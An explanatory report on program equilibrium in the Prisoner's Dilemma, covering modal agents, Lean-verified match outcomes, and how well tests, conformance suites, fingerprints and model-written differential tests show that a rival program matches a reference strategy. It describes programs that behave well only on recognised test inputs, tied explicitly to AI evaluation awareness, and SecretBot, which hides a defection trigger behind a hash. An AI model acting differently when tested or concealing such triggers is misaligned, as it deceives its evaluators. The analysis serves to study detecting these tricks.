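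The logic of □, known as GL or provability logic, also has an algorithm for deciding whether two formulas are equivalent. If two rank-0 agents have equivalent formulas, they make the same moves against every modal agent, and every modal agent treats them the same. This solves both earlier problems, because Rice's theorem does not apply to this restricted class and TextBot is not a modal agent.

The formula does have to be correct. Anyone who receives a rival as source code must first prove that the code follows the formula.

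### Is there only one FairBot?

Definitions that look different from FairBot's are often equivalent to it. CIMCIC, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Suppose proofs can be any length. If PA proves this implication, CIMCIC cooperates, and PA can prove that it does, because a proof that exists can be checked. Together with the implication, this gives a proof that the opponent cooperates. Conversely, a proof that the opponent cooperates proves the implication. So CIMCIC cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, which is FairBot's rule.

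Several such coincidences prompted an August 2026 forum post, *Is there only one FairBot?*, which asks whether every rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself must be FairBot. A commenter who had worked on the question with the language model Claude answered that this is true at modal depth 1 but false from depth 2 on. Depth is the number of □ symbols nested inside one another. The comment gives only a sketch, but its claims can be checked by hand.

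At depth 1, an agent can take into account only whether PA proves Q, whether PA proves the opposite, and whether PA proves a contradiction. That leaves four situations:

1. PA proves a contradiction, and therefore proves everything.
2. PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.
3. PA is consistent and proves that the opponent defects.
4. PA proves neither.

An agent's formula picks C or D for each of the four situations, so there are 16 possible agents. An unexploitable agent must defect in situation 3, and also in situation 4, because some opponents defect without PA being able to prove it. One example is an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction. It always defects, but if PA could prove this, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

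Four agents remain:

| Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Formula | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D | always false (DefectBot) | D |
| C | D | PA proves a contradiction | D |
| D | C | □Q, and PA is consistent | D |
| C | C | □Q (FairBot) | C |

The agent in the second row always defects, because situation 1 never occurs. By the definition used in this report, it is equivalent to DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which, for every opponent, PA must prove that the two agents make the same move. PA cannot prove that the second agent defects, so by their definition it differs from DefectBot. An opponent could respond to this difference, for instance by cooperating only with agents that PA proves defect against DefectBot.

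The third agent is FairBot with the added condition that PA is consistent. This condition is true, but it prevents copies of the agent from cooperating with each other. To cooperate, the agent needs a proof that its copy cooperates. Such a proof would also show that PA is consistent, which again contradicts Gödel's theorem. Both copies therefore defect and get 1 point each, while two FairBots get 3 each. Only FairBot meets both requirements, so the claim about depth 1 is correct.

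The counterexample at depth 2 uses the formula □□Q. Call it DoubleFairBot:

```
DoubleFairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that
       "there is a proof that opponent(DoubleFairBot) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

DoubleFairBot is unexploitable because if PA proves that there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, then that proof exists and the opponent does cooperate. DoubleFairBot also cooperates with its copy. If PA proves that the copy cooperates, PA can also prove that this proof exists, which makes DoubleFairBot cooperate. Löb's theorem then gives a proof that it cooperates.

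Yet PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and not with DoubleFairBot. For its check on how the opponent treats DefectBot, PrudentBot uses PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. In the ladder calculation, PA+1 proves whatever is true from level 1 on. The moves are:

| Level | FairBot vs DefectBot | DoubleFairBot vs DefectBot | PrudentBot vs FairBot | PrudentBot vs DoubleFairBot |
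|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 and above | D | D | C | D |

FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, so PA+1 can prove that it defects. DoubleFairBot defects against DefectBot only from level 2 on, and PA+1 cannot prove that it does, because that would mean proving PA+1's own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against DoubleFairBot, and DoubleFairBot defects too, since it never cooperates with a defector. Each gets 1 point, whereas PrudentBot and FairBot get 3 each when they meet.

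If everything PA proves is true, then PA proves a statement exactly when it proves that a proof of the statement exists. So FairBot and DoubleFairBot always make the same move when they receive the same text as self. The substitution test from the previous section would accept DoubleFairBot as a perfect FairBot because it compares only the programs' own moves, while PrudentBot responds to what it can prove about those moves. A reply in the thread adds that if you cannot prove DoubleFairBot defects against DefectBot, you cannot prove it is unexploitable either.

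PrudentBot can handle this case by using a stronger system, PA+2, for its second check. PA+2 also assumes that PA+1 is consistent, so it proves whatever is true from level 2 on, and PrudentBot and DoubleFairBot then cooperate. Barasz and colleagues recommend such changes because they let PrudentBot cooperate with more agents without making it exploitable. However, an agent with the formula □□□Q would require PA+3, and one could add □ symbols indefinitely. All the resulting agents are unexploitable and cooperate with their copies, but no two are equivalent. For any fixed version of PrudentBot, some of these agents will fail its test.

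### When proofs have a length limit

Modal agents can search through infinitely many proofs, which real programs cannot do. Barasz and colleagues say that, with the right parameters, all their theorems also hold for versions with a limited proof search. Critch and colleagues, however, call it unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to prove this for every modal agent. Recent work in Lean identifies the difficulty.

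*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper, is the first of two Lean projects by the same group. It covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, including each program against itself. The researchers wrote a proof of the outcome for every pair. They also built an automated pipeline that turns plain-language descriptions of strategies into theorems checked by Lean. The pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes without help. This is a good result, but the researchers already knew that all 45 statements were true and provable.

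The larger project by Duclaux and colleagues covers twelve programs and 78 pairs. They designed the definitions and theorem statements, and agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. Lean checks every step, so readers don't need to trust the language models, but they do need to trust Lean and the logic library that the project builds on, as well as ten definitions that determine what the theorems mean.

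About 96,000 of the lines prove that if a statement has a short proof, then the proof system can also prove, at moderate length, that this short proof exists. Earlier work assumed a stronger version of this fact to show that two copies of DupocBot cooperate.

The project settles 69 of the 78 pairs. The other nine all depend on the same difficulty, which is how long a proof must be to show that a search for proofs will fail. One might expect that if a search up to length k finds nothing, a proof of this also fits within k. A small program refutes that:

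```
AntiBot(k)(opponent):
    if there is a proof, of length at most k,
       that AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k):
        return C
    return D
```

AntiBot cooperates if it finds a proof of length k or less that its opponent defects, and defects otherwise. Suppose it plays a copy of itself. If it found such a proof, both programs would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, which cannot happen in a sound system. So AntiBot finds no proof and defects, as does its copy. The statement that the copy defects is therefore true but has no proof of length k or less. This shows that a failed search does not always have a proof of its failure within the same limit, since such a proof would also establish that AntiBot defects.

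This problem arises in the match between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, which the previous section left open. CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates because it fails to prove that DupocBot's text is CupodBot's text. That statement is false, so it has no proof if the system is consistent, but an inconsistent system would prove every statement, including this one. To show that CupodTrollBot's search fails, DupocBot must therefore in effect prove that no proof of length up to about k derives a contradiction in the system.

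Such a proof exists for each k, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to rule out. But nobody knows whether it fits within about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem. Logicians have shown only that the proof must have at least k^c symbols for some positive constant c, and this minimum may be far below k. If the proof fits, DupocBot and CupodTrollBot cooperate and get 3 each. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 4, while CupodTrollBot gets 0.

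PrudentBot is affected even when it plays a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues analyse a version that uses the same limit k for both of its checks. At large k, two copies cooperate if the required proof of failure fits within the limit, and defect if it does not. The same is true when this PrudentBot plays DupocBot. The unlimited PrudentBot solves the problem by using PA+1 for its second check. Programs with limits can do the equivalent by allowing longer proofs in that check. The forum post *yet more modal combat* mentions that a search with a much higher limit than another can prove that the other fails by going through all the shorter proofs. So Barasz and colleagues may well be right that suitable parameters exist, but using the same k everywhere may not be enough.

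Most of these Lean theorems concern the outcomes of particular matches. A proof that DupocBot and its copy cooperate covers one match, while equivalence over all programs is a claim about matches against infinitely many opponents.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result about DIMCID(k) that covers every opponent. DIMCID(k), a program from Critch and colleagues, defects if it can prove, within length k, that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. It defects against CooperateBot, even though CooperateBot never defects. Critch and colleagues had incorrectly stated that DIMCID(k) cooperates in this case.

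The statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is automatically true if DIMCID does not cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove this statement, which would make DIMCID defect. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID does defect once k is large enough. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour, so it holds for every opponent. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that DIMCID is behaviourally equivalent to DefectBot.

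DIMCID(k) defects against any given opponent once k is large enough, but how large k must be depends on the opponent. The proof system has only finitely many proofs of length at most k, and DIMCID(k) needs a separate proof for each opponent because the statement it tries to prove names that opponent. So for any fixed k, it can find proofs for only finitely many opponents, and it cooperates with all the others. DefectBot never cooperates, so even DIMCID(1,000,000,000) acts differently from DefectBot against all but finitely many programs.

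To use the theorem, a player would have to restrict X to opponents for which the chosen k is large enough. The proof shows that a threshold for k exists for each opponent but does not give its value.

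## What a finite set of tests can show

When nobody can find a proof that the opponent's program is equivalent to the known cooperative strategy, a player can run both on chosen inputs and compare their moves. If the moves match, the player knows only that the two programs agree on the inputs tried. Any conclusion about other inputs needs a further assumption.

### Eight programs as a test suite

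Sometimes even the reference program is too slow to run. DupocBot(k) searches all proofs up to length k, which eventually finishes but takes far too long in practice. Duclaux and colleagues therefore proved what their programs do instead of running them. A tester can look up DupocBot's moves in their results and run only the rival program.

Their main library contains CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that simulate the opponent:

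- TitForTatBot simulates the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- DBot simulates the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with MirrorBot, a helper program that simulates its own opponent against MirrorBot and copies the result.

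Each row of this table gives one program's own moves against the opponents in the columns, for large k:

| Program | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| TitForTatBot | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| DBot | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
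| OBot | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| EBot | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| DupocBot | C | D | C | D* | D | D* | C | D |
| CupodBot | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

DupocBot and TitForTatBot differ only against OBot and CupodBot. A player who tests with the other six programs will therefore accept TitForTatBot as DupocBot.

That mistake can lower a program's score. OBot defects against DupocBot and TitForTatBot because both defect against DefectBot. DupocBot finds no proof that OBot cooperates, so it defects too and gets 1. TitForTatBot cooperates because OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and it gets 0 while OBot gets 4. Duclaux and colleagues note that OBot can therefore invade a population of TitForTatBots, whereas no program in the library earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot itself does.

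The two starred entries depend on the bounded consistency problem from the previous section. DBot and EBot cooperate with DupocBot only because DupocBot's proof search fails against DefectBot, and DupocBot could cooperate with them only if it found a short proof that this search fails. The table follows the paper's convention of assuming that no such proof fits within k symbols.

If the proof does fit, both starred entries become C. TitForTatBot would then differ from DupocBot on four of the eight tests instead of two. But DupocBot's row would become identical to CupodBot's, so a tester could not distinguish the two even with all eight tests. For now, a tester who sees a rival cooperate with DBot cannot tell whether DupocBot would do the same.

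A good suite can be small if the player already knows a lot about the rival. Suppose the rival must be one of these eight programs. Only DupocBot and CupodBot defect against OBot and cooperate with TitForTatBot, so these two tests rule out the other six. Neither test involves a starred entry. But the player learns little from these tests about programs outside the library. CIMCIC, for instance, makes the same moves as DupocBot against all eight.

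The player also has to know that k is large enough for the table to apply. DupocBot defects against DefectBot at every k, but it cooperates with CooperateBot only above some threshold, which the proof does not give.

### When a rival can tell a test from the match

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a general result about games in which a program receives only partial information about its opponent, such as the opponent's results on a set of tests, instead of reading its full source code.

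A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always change what their program does without the opponent noticing. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any information it might receive about the opponent, and any action, there must be another program that takes that action when it receives that information and looks the same to the opponent as the original program.

By the theorem, if both players have undetectable deviations, pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks a program at random) lead to exactly the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, in which players choose actions instead of programs. A pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is a pair of actions such that neither player gains by changing only their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only one is mutual defection.

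The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose programs p and q form a program equilibrium, and that p plays a while q plays b.
2. Let x be player 1's best reply to b. By assumption, there is a program p' that looks the same as p to the opponent and plays x when it receives the information about q.
3. If player 1 submits p' instead of p, then q receives the same information as before, so it still plays b. The outcome is now x against b.
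4. Player 1 cannot gain from this switch, because p and q were in equilibrium. So a was already a best reply to b.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so a and b form a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, if a and b form a Nash equilibrium, the players can submit programs that always play a and b. Neither player can gain by switching programs, because the other player's program would not respond to the change.

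In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperation cannot last. If both programs cooperated, player 1 could submit a program that looks the same but defects, and get 4 instead of 3.

Tests are the authors' own example. If a player observes only how the rival behaves on certain test inputs, the rival can do anything it likes on all the others. Here is a rival for a suite T:

```
TestAware(opponent):
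    if opponent's text is in T:
        return Reference(opponent)
    return D
```

TestAware gets a perfect score on T and defects against everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter such behaviour only if the program cannot distinguish test inputs from those of the real interaction. They add that this is the concern behind "evaluation awareness", an AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

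The theorem's condition is hard to meet when players can choose from only a few programs, because every group of programs that look the same to the opponent must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four such groups. The six tests that fail to separate DupocBot from TitForTatBot divide the library into seven groups, so the theorem doesn't apply to that library. The theorem becomes relevant when players can write any program they like, including TestAware.

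The simplest way to make a test look like the match is to run the rival on the exact program that the player will submit. A deterministic rival then receives the same input in the test and in the match, so it must make the same move.

A single test can also be enough to deter cheating if the player draws the test and match programs from the same pool. Suppose a player writes many versions of a program that all cooperate with the rival, then runs the rival on one picked at random. If the rival cooperates, the player submits another version picked at random, and otherwise submits DefectBot. A rival that defects against a fraction p of the versions passes with probability 1 − p and then earns 3 + p on average. If it fails, it gets 1. Its expected payoff is (1 − p)(3 + p) + p, or 3 − p − p², which is less than the 3 points it would get by cooperating with every version. So with these payoffs,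 cheating lowers the rival's expected payoff, provided that the rival's author cannot predict the draw.

### How much random tests show

Suppose a player tests the rival's program on 300 random inputs and finds no difference from the reference. If the two programs differed on 1% of inputs, the chance of finding no difference would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower still if they differed on more. The player can therefore say with 95% confidence that the programs differ on at most about 1% of inputs.

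As a rule of thumb, if n tests find no difference, the upper limit on how often the program differs from the strategy is about 3/n, so it takes 3,000 tests to bring the limit down to 0.1%. This limit applies only if the player draws the inputs independently from a known distribution. Tests that a person or a language model chooses may be better at finding mistakes, but they give no such limit.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the player used. For example, a player might test whether a rival behaves like FairBot by giving it 300 random strings of characters as opponents. Almost none of these strings would be working programs, so FairBot would find no proof that they cooperate and would defect every time. If the rival were DefectBot, it would also defect every time, and the player could correctly conclude that it differs from FairBot on less than 1% of random strings.

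Something similar can happen in a repeated game. Suppose a rival plays tit for tat but starts to defect if its opponent cooperates in each of the first 20 rounds. If the player tests random sequences of 20 moves, only one in 1,048,576 consists entirely of cooperation. But against a player who uses tit for tat, the rival will start to defect in every match that lasts longer than 20 rounds.

A player needs to run a randomised program several times on the same input. FairBot never cooperates with DefectBot, whereas epsilon-GroundedFairBot cooperates with it with probability epsilon. If epsilon is 0.05, the chance of seeing no cooperation in n runs is 0.95^n, so the player needs 59 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the program cooperate at least once.

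A single cooperation would prove that the rival does not behave like FairBot. If the rival never cooperates in 59 runs, the player has good evidence that epsilon is below 0.05. But epsilon could still be 0.001, and the player would then need 2,995 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a cooperation. Distinguishing an epsilon of 0.05 from one of 0.06, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes roughly 5,600 runs.

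### A secret history

Random tests work well for accidental mistakes that affect a reasonable share of inputs. But the author of a rival program can choose where it deviates. Here is a strategy for a repeated game that takes the opponent's moves so far as its input:

```
SecretBot(history):
    if the first 20 moves of history are SECRET:
        return D
    return tit for tat's move
```

SECRET is a sequence of 20 moves chosen by the author. If the opponent plays that sequence, SecretBot defects in every later round. Otherwise, SecretBot plays tit for tat.

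To test for such a rule, the player can make 20 moves and then cooperate. Tit for tat always cooperates after that, while SecretBot defects if the 20 moves were the secret. There are 1,048,576 possible secrets, so 300 random tests have about a one in 3,500 chance of finding the right one. For a 95% chance, the player would have to try 996,148 different sequences.

The earlier statistical limit is still correct, and SecretBot differs from tit for tat on less than 1% of random histories. But the player can infer little about the match from this, because an author who has read the player's program can work out which moves it will make and use those as the secret. SecretBot would then pass nearly any random test and defect in the real game.

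If the player's program is deterministic, the player can catch this trick by simulating the whole match. But the simulation tests only one history. If the player later changes the program, or if the program uses random numbers, SecretBot may see a history that the simulation didn't test.

A player who has the source code can also look for the secret there, and the symbolic execution tools from the previous section would find it quickly. To prevent this, the author can store only a cryptographic hash of the secret, a number that is easy to compute from the secret but practically impossible to reverse. The program then hashes the opponent's first 20 moves and compares the result with the stored number. A computer can still try every sequence of 20 moves, but trying every sequence of 200 is infeasible, even for a player who can read the whole program and see where the hidden rule is.

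### Test suites that guarantee equivalence

In software engineering, *conformance testing* means checking whether an unknown machine behaves like its specification. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain that no finite set of tests can be sufficient in general, because a faulty machine may behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains and go wrong afterwards.

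If the player knows an upper limit on the rival's number of states, a finite set of tests can prove that the rival is equivalent to the reference. The idea goes back to Moore and Hennie in the 1950s and 1960s. A test suite is *m-complete* if every machine that has at most m states and passes all the tests is equivalent to the reference. Passing such a suite proves equivalence only if the rival really has at most m states.

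A well-known way to build these suites is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow discovered independently in the 1970s. Suppose the rival may have up to e more states than the reference. As *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes it, each test joins three sequences of inputs:

- a sequence that takes the reference to one of its states, with one such sequence for each state;
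- any sequence of up to e + 1 further inputs;
- a sequence that helps to tell the reference's states apart.

The second part must be this long because reaching all the rival's extra states may take e further inputs, and testing the transitions from those states takes one more. The third part checks that the rival ended in a state that behaves like the expected one.

Tit for tat is a simple example. It has two states, and the opponent reaches one by doing nothing and the other by defecting once. Tit for tat cooperates in one state and defects in the other, so its next move shows which state it is in, and the third part isn't needed. If the rival may have one extra state, the suite has six histories of opponent moves: CC, CD, DCC, DCD, DDC and DDD. The player compares the two programs' moves after every round of each test. SlowForgiver, the three-state variant from the previous section, fails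 on DDC.

For tit for tat, this method gives 3 × 2^e tests:

| Extra states allowed | Number of tests | Length of the longest test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 moves |
| 1 | 6 | 3 moves |
| 10 | 3,072 | 12 moves |
| 21 | 6,291,456 | 23 moves |
| 30 | 3,221,225,472 | 32 moves |

SecretBot has 23 states, 21 more than tit for tat. It needs 20 to track how much of the secret it has seen, two to play tit for tat after a mismatch, and one to defect forever. The suite of more than six million tests is therefore sure to expose it. The suite has more tests than there are possible secrets because it also detects every other deviation that a program with 23 states could contain.

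The W-method saves much more work when the reference has many states. If the reference has ten states and the rival has at most eleven, trying all histories up to the necessary length would take 524,288 tests of 19 moves each, while the W-method needs at most 630 tests. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as roughly proportional to n² × i^(e+1), where n is the number of states in the reference, i is the number of possible inputs, and e is the number of extra states the rival may have. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) describes such methods as far more efficient than exhaustive search, though the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of extra states.

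Machines like SecretBot make this exponential growth unavoidable. Moore already described "combination lock" machines, which behave normally until they receive exactly the right sequence of inputs. Any test suite guaranteed to detect them has to try every combination.

It's also hard to know how many states an opponent's program might have. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states. Five variables allow 32 states, and testing for tit for tat would then take more than three billion tests. With ten variables, the number of tests has more than 300 digits. Some strategies need an unlimited number of states. For example, a strategy that plays whichever move its opponent has used more often needs a counter that can grow forever.

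Complete test suites are useful when a player knows a limit on the number of states in a rival's program but can't see its state table. For instance, a tournament might restrict each program's memory and let other players query the program without seeing its code. A player who can see the table can instead check equivalence directly with the product construction.

Vaandrager and Melse propose a different assumption that allows the rival many more states. They require that every state of the rival be reachable by playing a sequence of moves chosen to bring the reference to one of its states, and then at most k further moves. They show that the test suites of the W-method and some related methods are complete under this assumption too.

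For tit for tat with k = 3, the suite has 24 tests and covers some rivals with as many as 23 states. SecretBot has exactly 23 states but passes every test, because its last state is 20 moves deep and no test is longer than five moves. The new assumption suits ordinary programming mistakes, which often show up after a few steps. In one example from the paper, a model of a network server with 55 states and 13 inputs, k = 2 covers some faulty versions with as many as 9,309 states. But a programmer who wants to hide a behavior can place it deeper than the tests reach.

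### Learning the rival's states

A player can try to reconstruct the opponent's states from its moves and then compare the result with any reference, instead of testing the opponent against only one. Two groups proposed this for repeated games in the 1990s. In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996), Carmel and Markovitch had a player maintain a small finite-state model that agreed with all of the opponent's moves so far. The player used the best reply to this model and revised the model whenever a new move contradicted it.

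Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (1996) that learning an opponent's strategy can take exponential time, even if the opponent uses a fixed finite-state strategy. They also described a class of simpler strategies that a player can learn in polynomial time.

Experiments during a real match can also do lasting damage. Grim trigger, for example, cooperates until the opponent's first defection and then defects forever. Until that defection, it looks the same as tit for tat and CooperateBot, so the player has to defect to tell them apart. If the opponent is grim trigger, the player then cannot restore cooperation. Carmel and Markovitch discussed this risk in later work on exploration. A player who has a copy of the rival's program can avoid the problem by restarting it after each experiment.

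Modern learning algorithms usually build a model from the answers so far, then use a test suite to search for a history on which the model is wrong. If they find one, they improve the model and test again. The final result is therefore only as reliable as the last test suite. Given SecretBot, such an algorithm first builds the two-state model of tit for tat. If it then allows for ten extra states, it runs the 3,072 tests from the table. None is longer than 12 moves, so the algorithm reports that SecretBot is tit for tat.

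### Strategy fingerprints

Researchers who evolve strategies by computer often end up with thousands of programs, many of which play the same way despite having different code. To sort them, Ashlock and Kim developed *fingerprints*. A fingerprint describes a strategy by how it performs against a family of opponents rather than by its code.

*The Parametrized Probabilistic Finite State Transducer Probe Game Player Fingerprint Model* (Tsang, 2010) describes a method that plays a strategy against noisy versions of tit for tat, which cooperate with probability x, defect with probability y, and otherwise do what tit for tat would do. The strategy's fingerprint is its average score over a very long match, as a function of x and y. Strategies with different fingerprints must behave differently, but strategies with the same fingerprint may not be equivalent.

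Pavlov and Fortress-2 show how differently two programs with the same rule can behave. Pavlov starts by cooperating, then keeps its move if the opponent has just cooperated and changes it if the opponent has just defected. Fortress-2 follows the same rule but starts by defecting, so the two make opposite moves in every round if they face the same sequence of opponent moves. Against an opponent that always cooperates, Pavlov cooperates forever and Fortress-2 defects forever, so the opponent gets 3 points per round against Pavlov and none against Fortress-2.

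Yet Pavlov and Fortress-2 have the same fingerprint. Against an opponent that defects at random in 1% of rounds, both strategies change their move about once every hundred rounds, so in the long run each cooperates half the time. With the payoffs used here, both earn about 3.47 points per round on average. Their first moves don't affect this average.

Tsang solves this problem by giving earlier rounds more weight. His fingerprint records how often each of the four possible pairs of moves occurs. In most of his examples, the first round counts for 20% of the total, and each later round counts for 80% as much as the one before. This weighting separates Pavlov from Fortress-2.

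Differences that appear late in a match hardly affect the fingerprint. One of Tsang's theorems implies that if two strategies agree on their first j moves, their fingerprints can differ by no more than the total weight of the later rounds. SecretBot and tit for tat agree on their first 20 moves, and the later rounds have a combined weight of only 1.2%. The actual difference is far smaller, because an opponent that moves at random would play the secret only about once in a million matches, so giving later rounds more weight would not help much.

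The opponents in Tsang's simplest version also have no memory beyond the last move, so they cannot distinguish histories that contain the same responses in a different order. Tsang proves that two strategies have the same fingerprint exactly when they give the same total probability to each group of such histories. So even an exact fingerprint match, measured without error, doesn't prove that two strategies are equivalent.

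Tests can also miss cooperation in some strategies, rather than defection. Tsang describes Fortress-3, which cooperates only after its opponent defects twice, as a kind of password. Its fingerprint is close to that of a strategy that always defects. A player who tests it only with cooperative opponents would never see it cooperate.

The Axelrod library, an open-source Python package, is a large public collection of strategies for repeated games that a player can use as references or test opponents. It already contained 136 strategies when *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) introduced it, and it can also estimate Ashlock and Kim's fingerprints by simulation. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) explains that working code matters because researchers have proposed hundreds of strategies over the past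 50 years but often published only fragments of code or incomplete descriptions, and the original code from Axelrod's first tournament is lost. The library at least lets two people make sure they mean the same program when they say that a rival plays like a known strategy. But a rival that matches its reference against all 136 opponents has still faced only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, and its author can look up which opponents are in the library.

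## Experiments with tests written by language models

A language model can read a rival program's source code and write test inputs aimed at anything that looks suspicious. Random tests ignore the code, and test suites that guarantee equivalence soon become too large to run. Researchers have tried model-written tests on ordinary software since at least 2023, and their results give some idea of how well such tests might work on a rival program.

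### How the tests work

In differential testing, a generator produces inputs, and the tester runs both programs on each input and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ, the tester simplifies the input step by step, keeping each change only if the programs still disagree. Engineers at the computer company DIGITAL used this method on C compilers in the 1990s. If two compilers gave different results for the same program, at least one probably had a bug, and the engineers didn't need to know the correct result in advance.

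For example, a tester might compare tit for tat with SlowForgiver, the variant that is slower to cooperate again after two defections in a row. A random generator produces the opponent moves C, D, C, D, D, C, C, D. After the sixth move, tit for tat cooperates and SlowForgiver defects. The tester can cut the first three moves and the last two and still see this difference. That leaves D, D, C, and removing any one of these moves eliminates the difference.

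Property-based testing needs only one program. The tester states a property that should hold for every valid input, and a library generates inputs to find one that violates the property. QuickCheck, a Haskell library, made the method popular after 2000, and Hypothesis is a similar library for Python. By default, Hypothesis tries 100 inputs. If one fails, Hypothesis reduces it to a smaller input that still fails.

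A program can satisfy a property and still be wrong. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts a list. A natural property is that the output is in order. But a faulty function that loses some elements also returns an ordered list, so the tester must also check that the output has the same elements as the input.

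A language model can help by choosing the inputs. Random tests would almost never expose the earlier rival that plays tit for tat but always defects in round 777, but a model that reads the code and notices the line about that round can suggest testing it. Its guesses don't have to be reliable, because running both programs on the suggested input shows whether they differ there. A model can also write the properties to test, but then its mistakes matter more, because a good program will fail a wrong property.

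### Finding an input on which two programs differ

*Mokav* (Etemadi, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,535 pairs of Python programs from Codeforces, a programming competition website. Each pair is one person's last wrong answer to a problem and their first correct one, so the programs are similar but certain to behave differently on at least one input.

The tool Mokav gives a language model both programs and one example input on which they agree. It also runs both programs on that input and lists for the model any variable that took a value in one program that it never took in the other. The model then generates ten new inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on them. If the outputs still agree, Mokav gives the model the results and prompts it again, for up to ten rounds.

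The programs in one pair read the lengths of four sticks and decide whether three of them can form a triangle. Both programs print "TRIANGLE" for the example input, 4 2 1 3. Mokav found the input 5 2 1 3, where the sticks can only lie flat in a line. One program prints "SEGMENT" for this input and the other prints "SIGMENT".

| Method | Pairs for which it found a difference |
|---|---|
| Pynguin, a test generator without a language model | 4.9% |
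| One request for 100 inputs, showing the model one program | 37.3% |
| Mokav, first round only | 58.9% |
| Mokav, up to ten rounds | 81.7% |
| Mokav without data from running the programs | 79.4% |
| Mokav without the example input or data from running it | 26.3% |
| Mokav with GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5 | 85.5% |

The example input made the biggest difference. Without it, Mokav did worse than the simple request that showed the model only one program, even though Mokav showed it both. Etemadi and colleagues explain that the model often could not tell what kind of input the programs accept. This should be less of a problem in a one-shot program game, where the source code of any working player is a valid input.

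Since every pair differed, the success rate can also be used to estimate the chance that a difference exists after a search finds none. If a player initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the rival differs from the reference, and a tool that finds 81.7% of differences finds none, that chance falls to about 15%. This assumes that the rival's difference is no harder to find than the mistakes in the competition programs. Mokav found a difference for 96% of pairs in the shortest tenth of the dataset and 72% in the longest tenth.

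For 178 pairs, no version of Mokav found a difference. Many of these required exact arithmetic. In one pair, the programs differ only in how they divide two whole numbers and round the result, and the two methods usually give the same answer. Current models are much stronger than the ones in this experiment and might solve some of these cases.

Rao, Ramananandro and colleagues (2024), in *DIFFSPEC*, tested three systems that are supposed to follow the same written standard for running eBPF programs, which are small programs that extend an operating system's kernel. They gave GPT-4 the standard, the systems' code and a list of past bugs. GPT-4 then listed differences in the code and wrote tests aimed at them.

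DiffSpec produced 1,901 tests on which at least two systems disagreed. A random generator found only 4 such tests among 200,000. Two simpler ways of prompting the model found 27 and 75 according to the paper's text, or 14 and 39 according to its results table. The gap is large either way, but it exaggerates DiffSpec's advantage, because DiffSpec writes ten test descriptions for every combination of a code difference and a bug type and so produces many more tests than the simpler prompts.

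Many of the tests also reveal the same fault. Rao and colleagues examined 200 of them by hand and identified four bugs, which the developers confirmed. One test read memory that contained only zeros, but Linux returned another number, which exposed some of the kernel's own memory. Other differences were harmless, such as those in tests that called helper functions. Similarly, one small change in an opponent's program may explain hundreds of inputs on which it differs from the reference.

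DiffSpec's results also suggest that a player should probably ask the model where the rival's code departs from the reference before asking it for tests. A version without summaries of each system's code produced 38 tests that revealed a difference, and a version with summaries produced 29. Adding a list of differences between the summaries raised the number to 159, and using differences taken directly from the code raised it to 200.

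*DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, July 2026), the most recent of these tools, compares a program before and after a change. Hu, Cadar and Pradel applied it to changes in large Python projects. It finds the public functions that lead to the changed code and gives the model instructions for calling them. After each round of tests, it marks the changed lines that have not yet run and prompts the model for tests that reach them.

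With the model GPT-5 mini, DiffTestGen showed a difference in behaviour for 350 of 439 changes. An earlier tool, Testora, did so for 251. When asked for five times as many tests, Testora wrote more than four times as many as DiffTestGen but reached only 277. Most of the improvement came from telling the model how to reach the changed code, which raised the number to 330 without any feedback about lines that had not run. The process cost about four cents per change.

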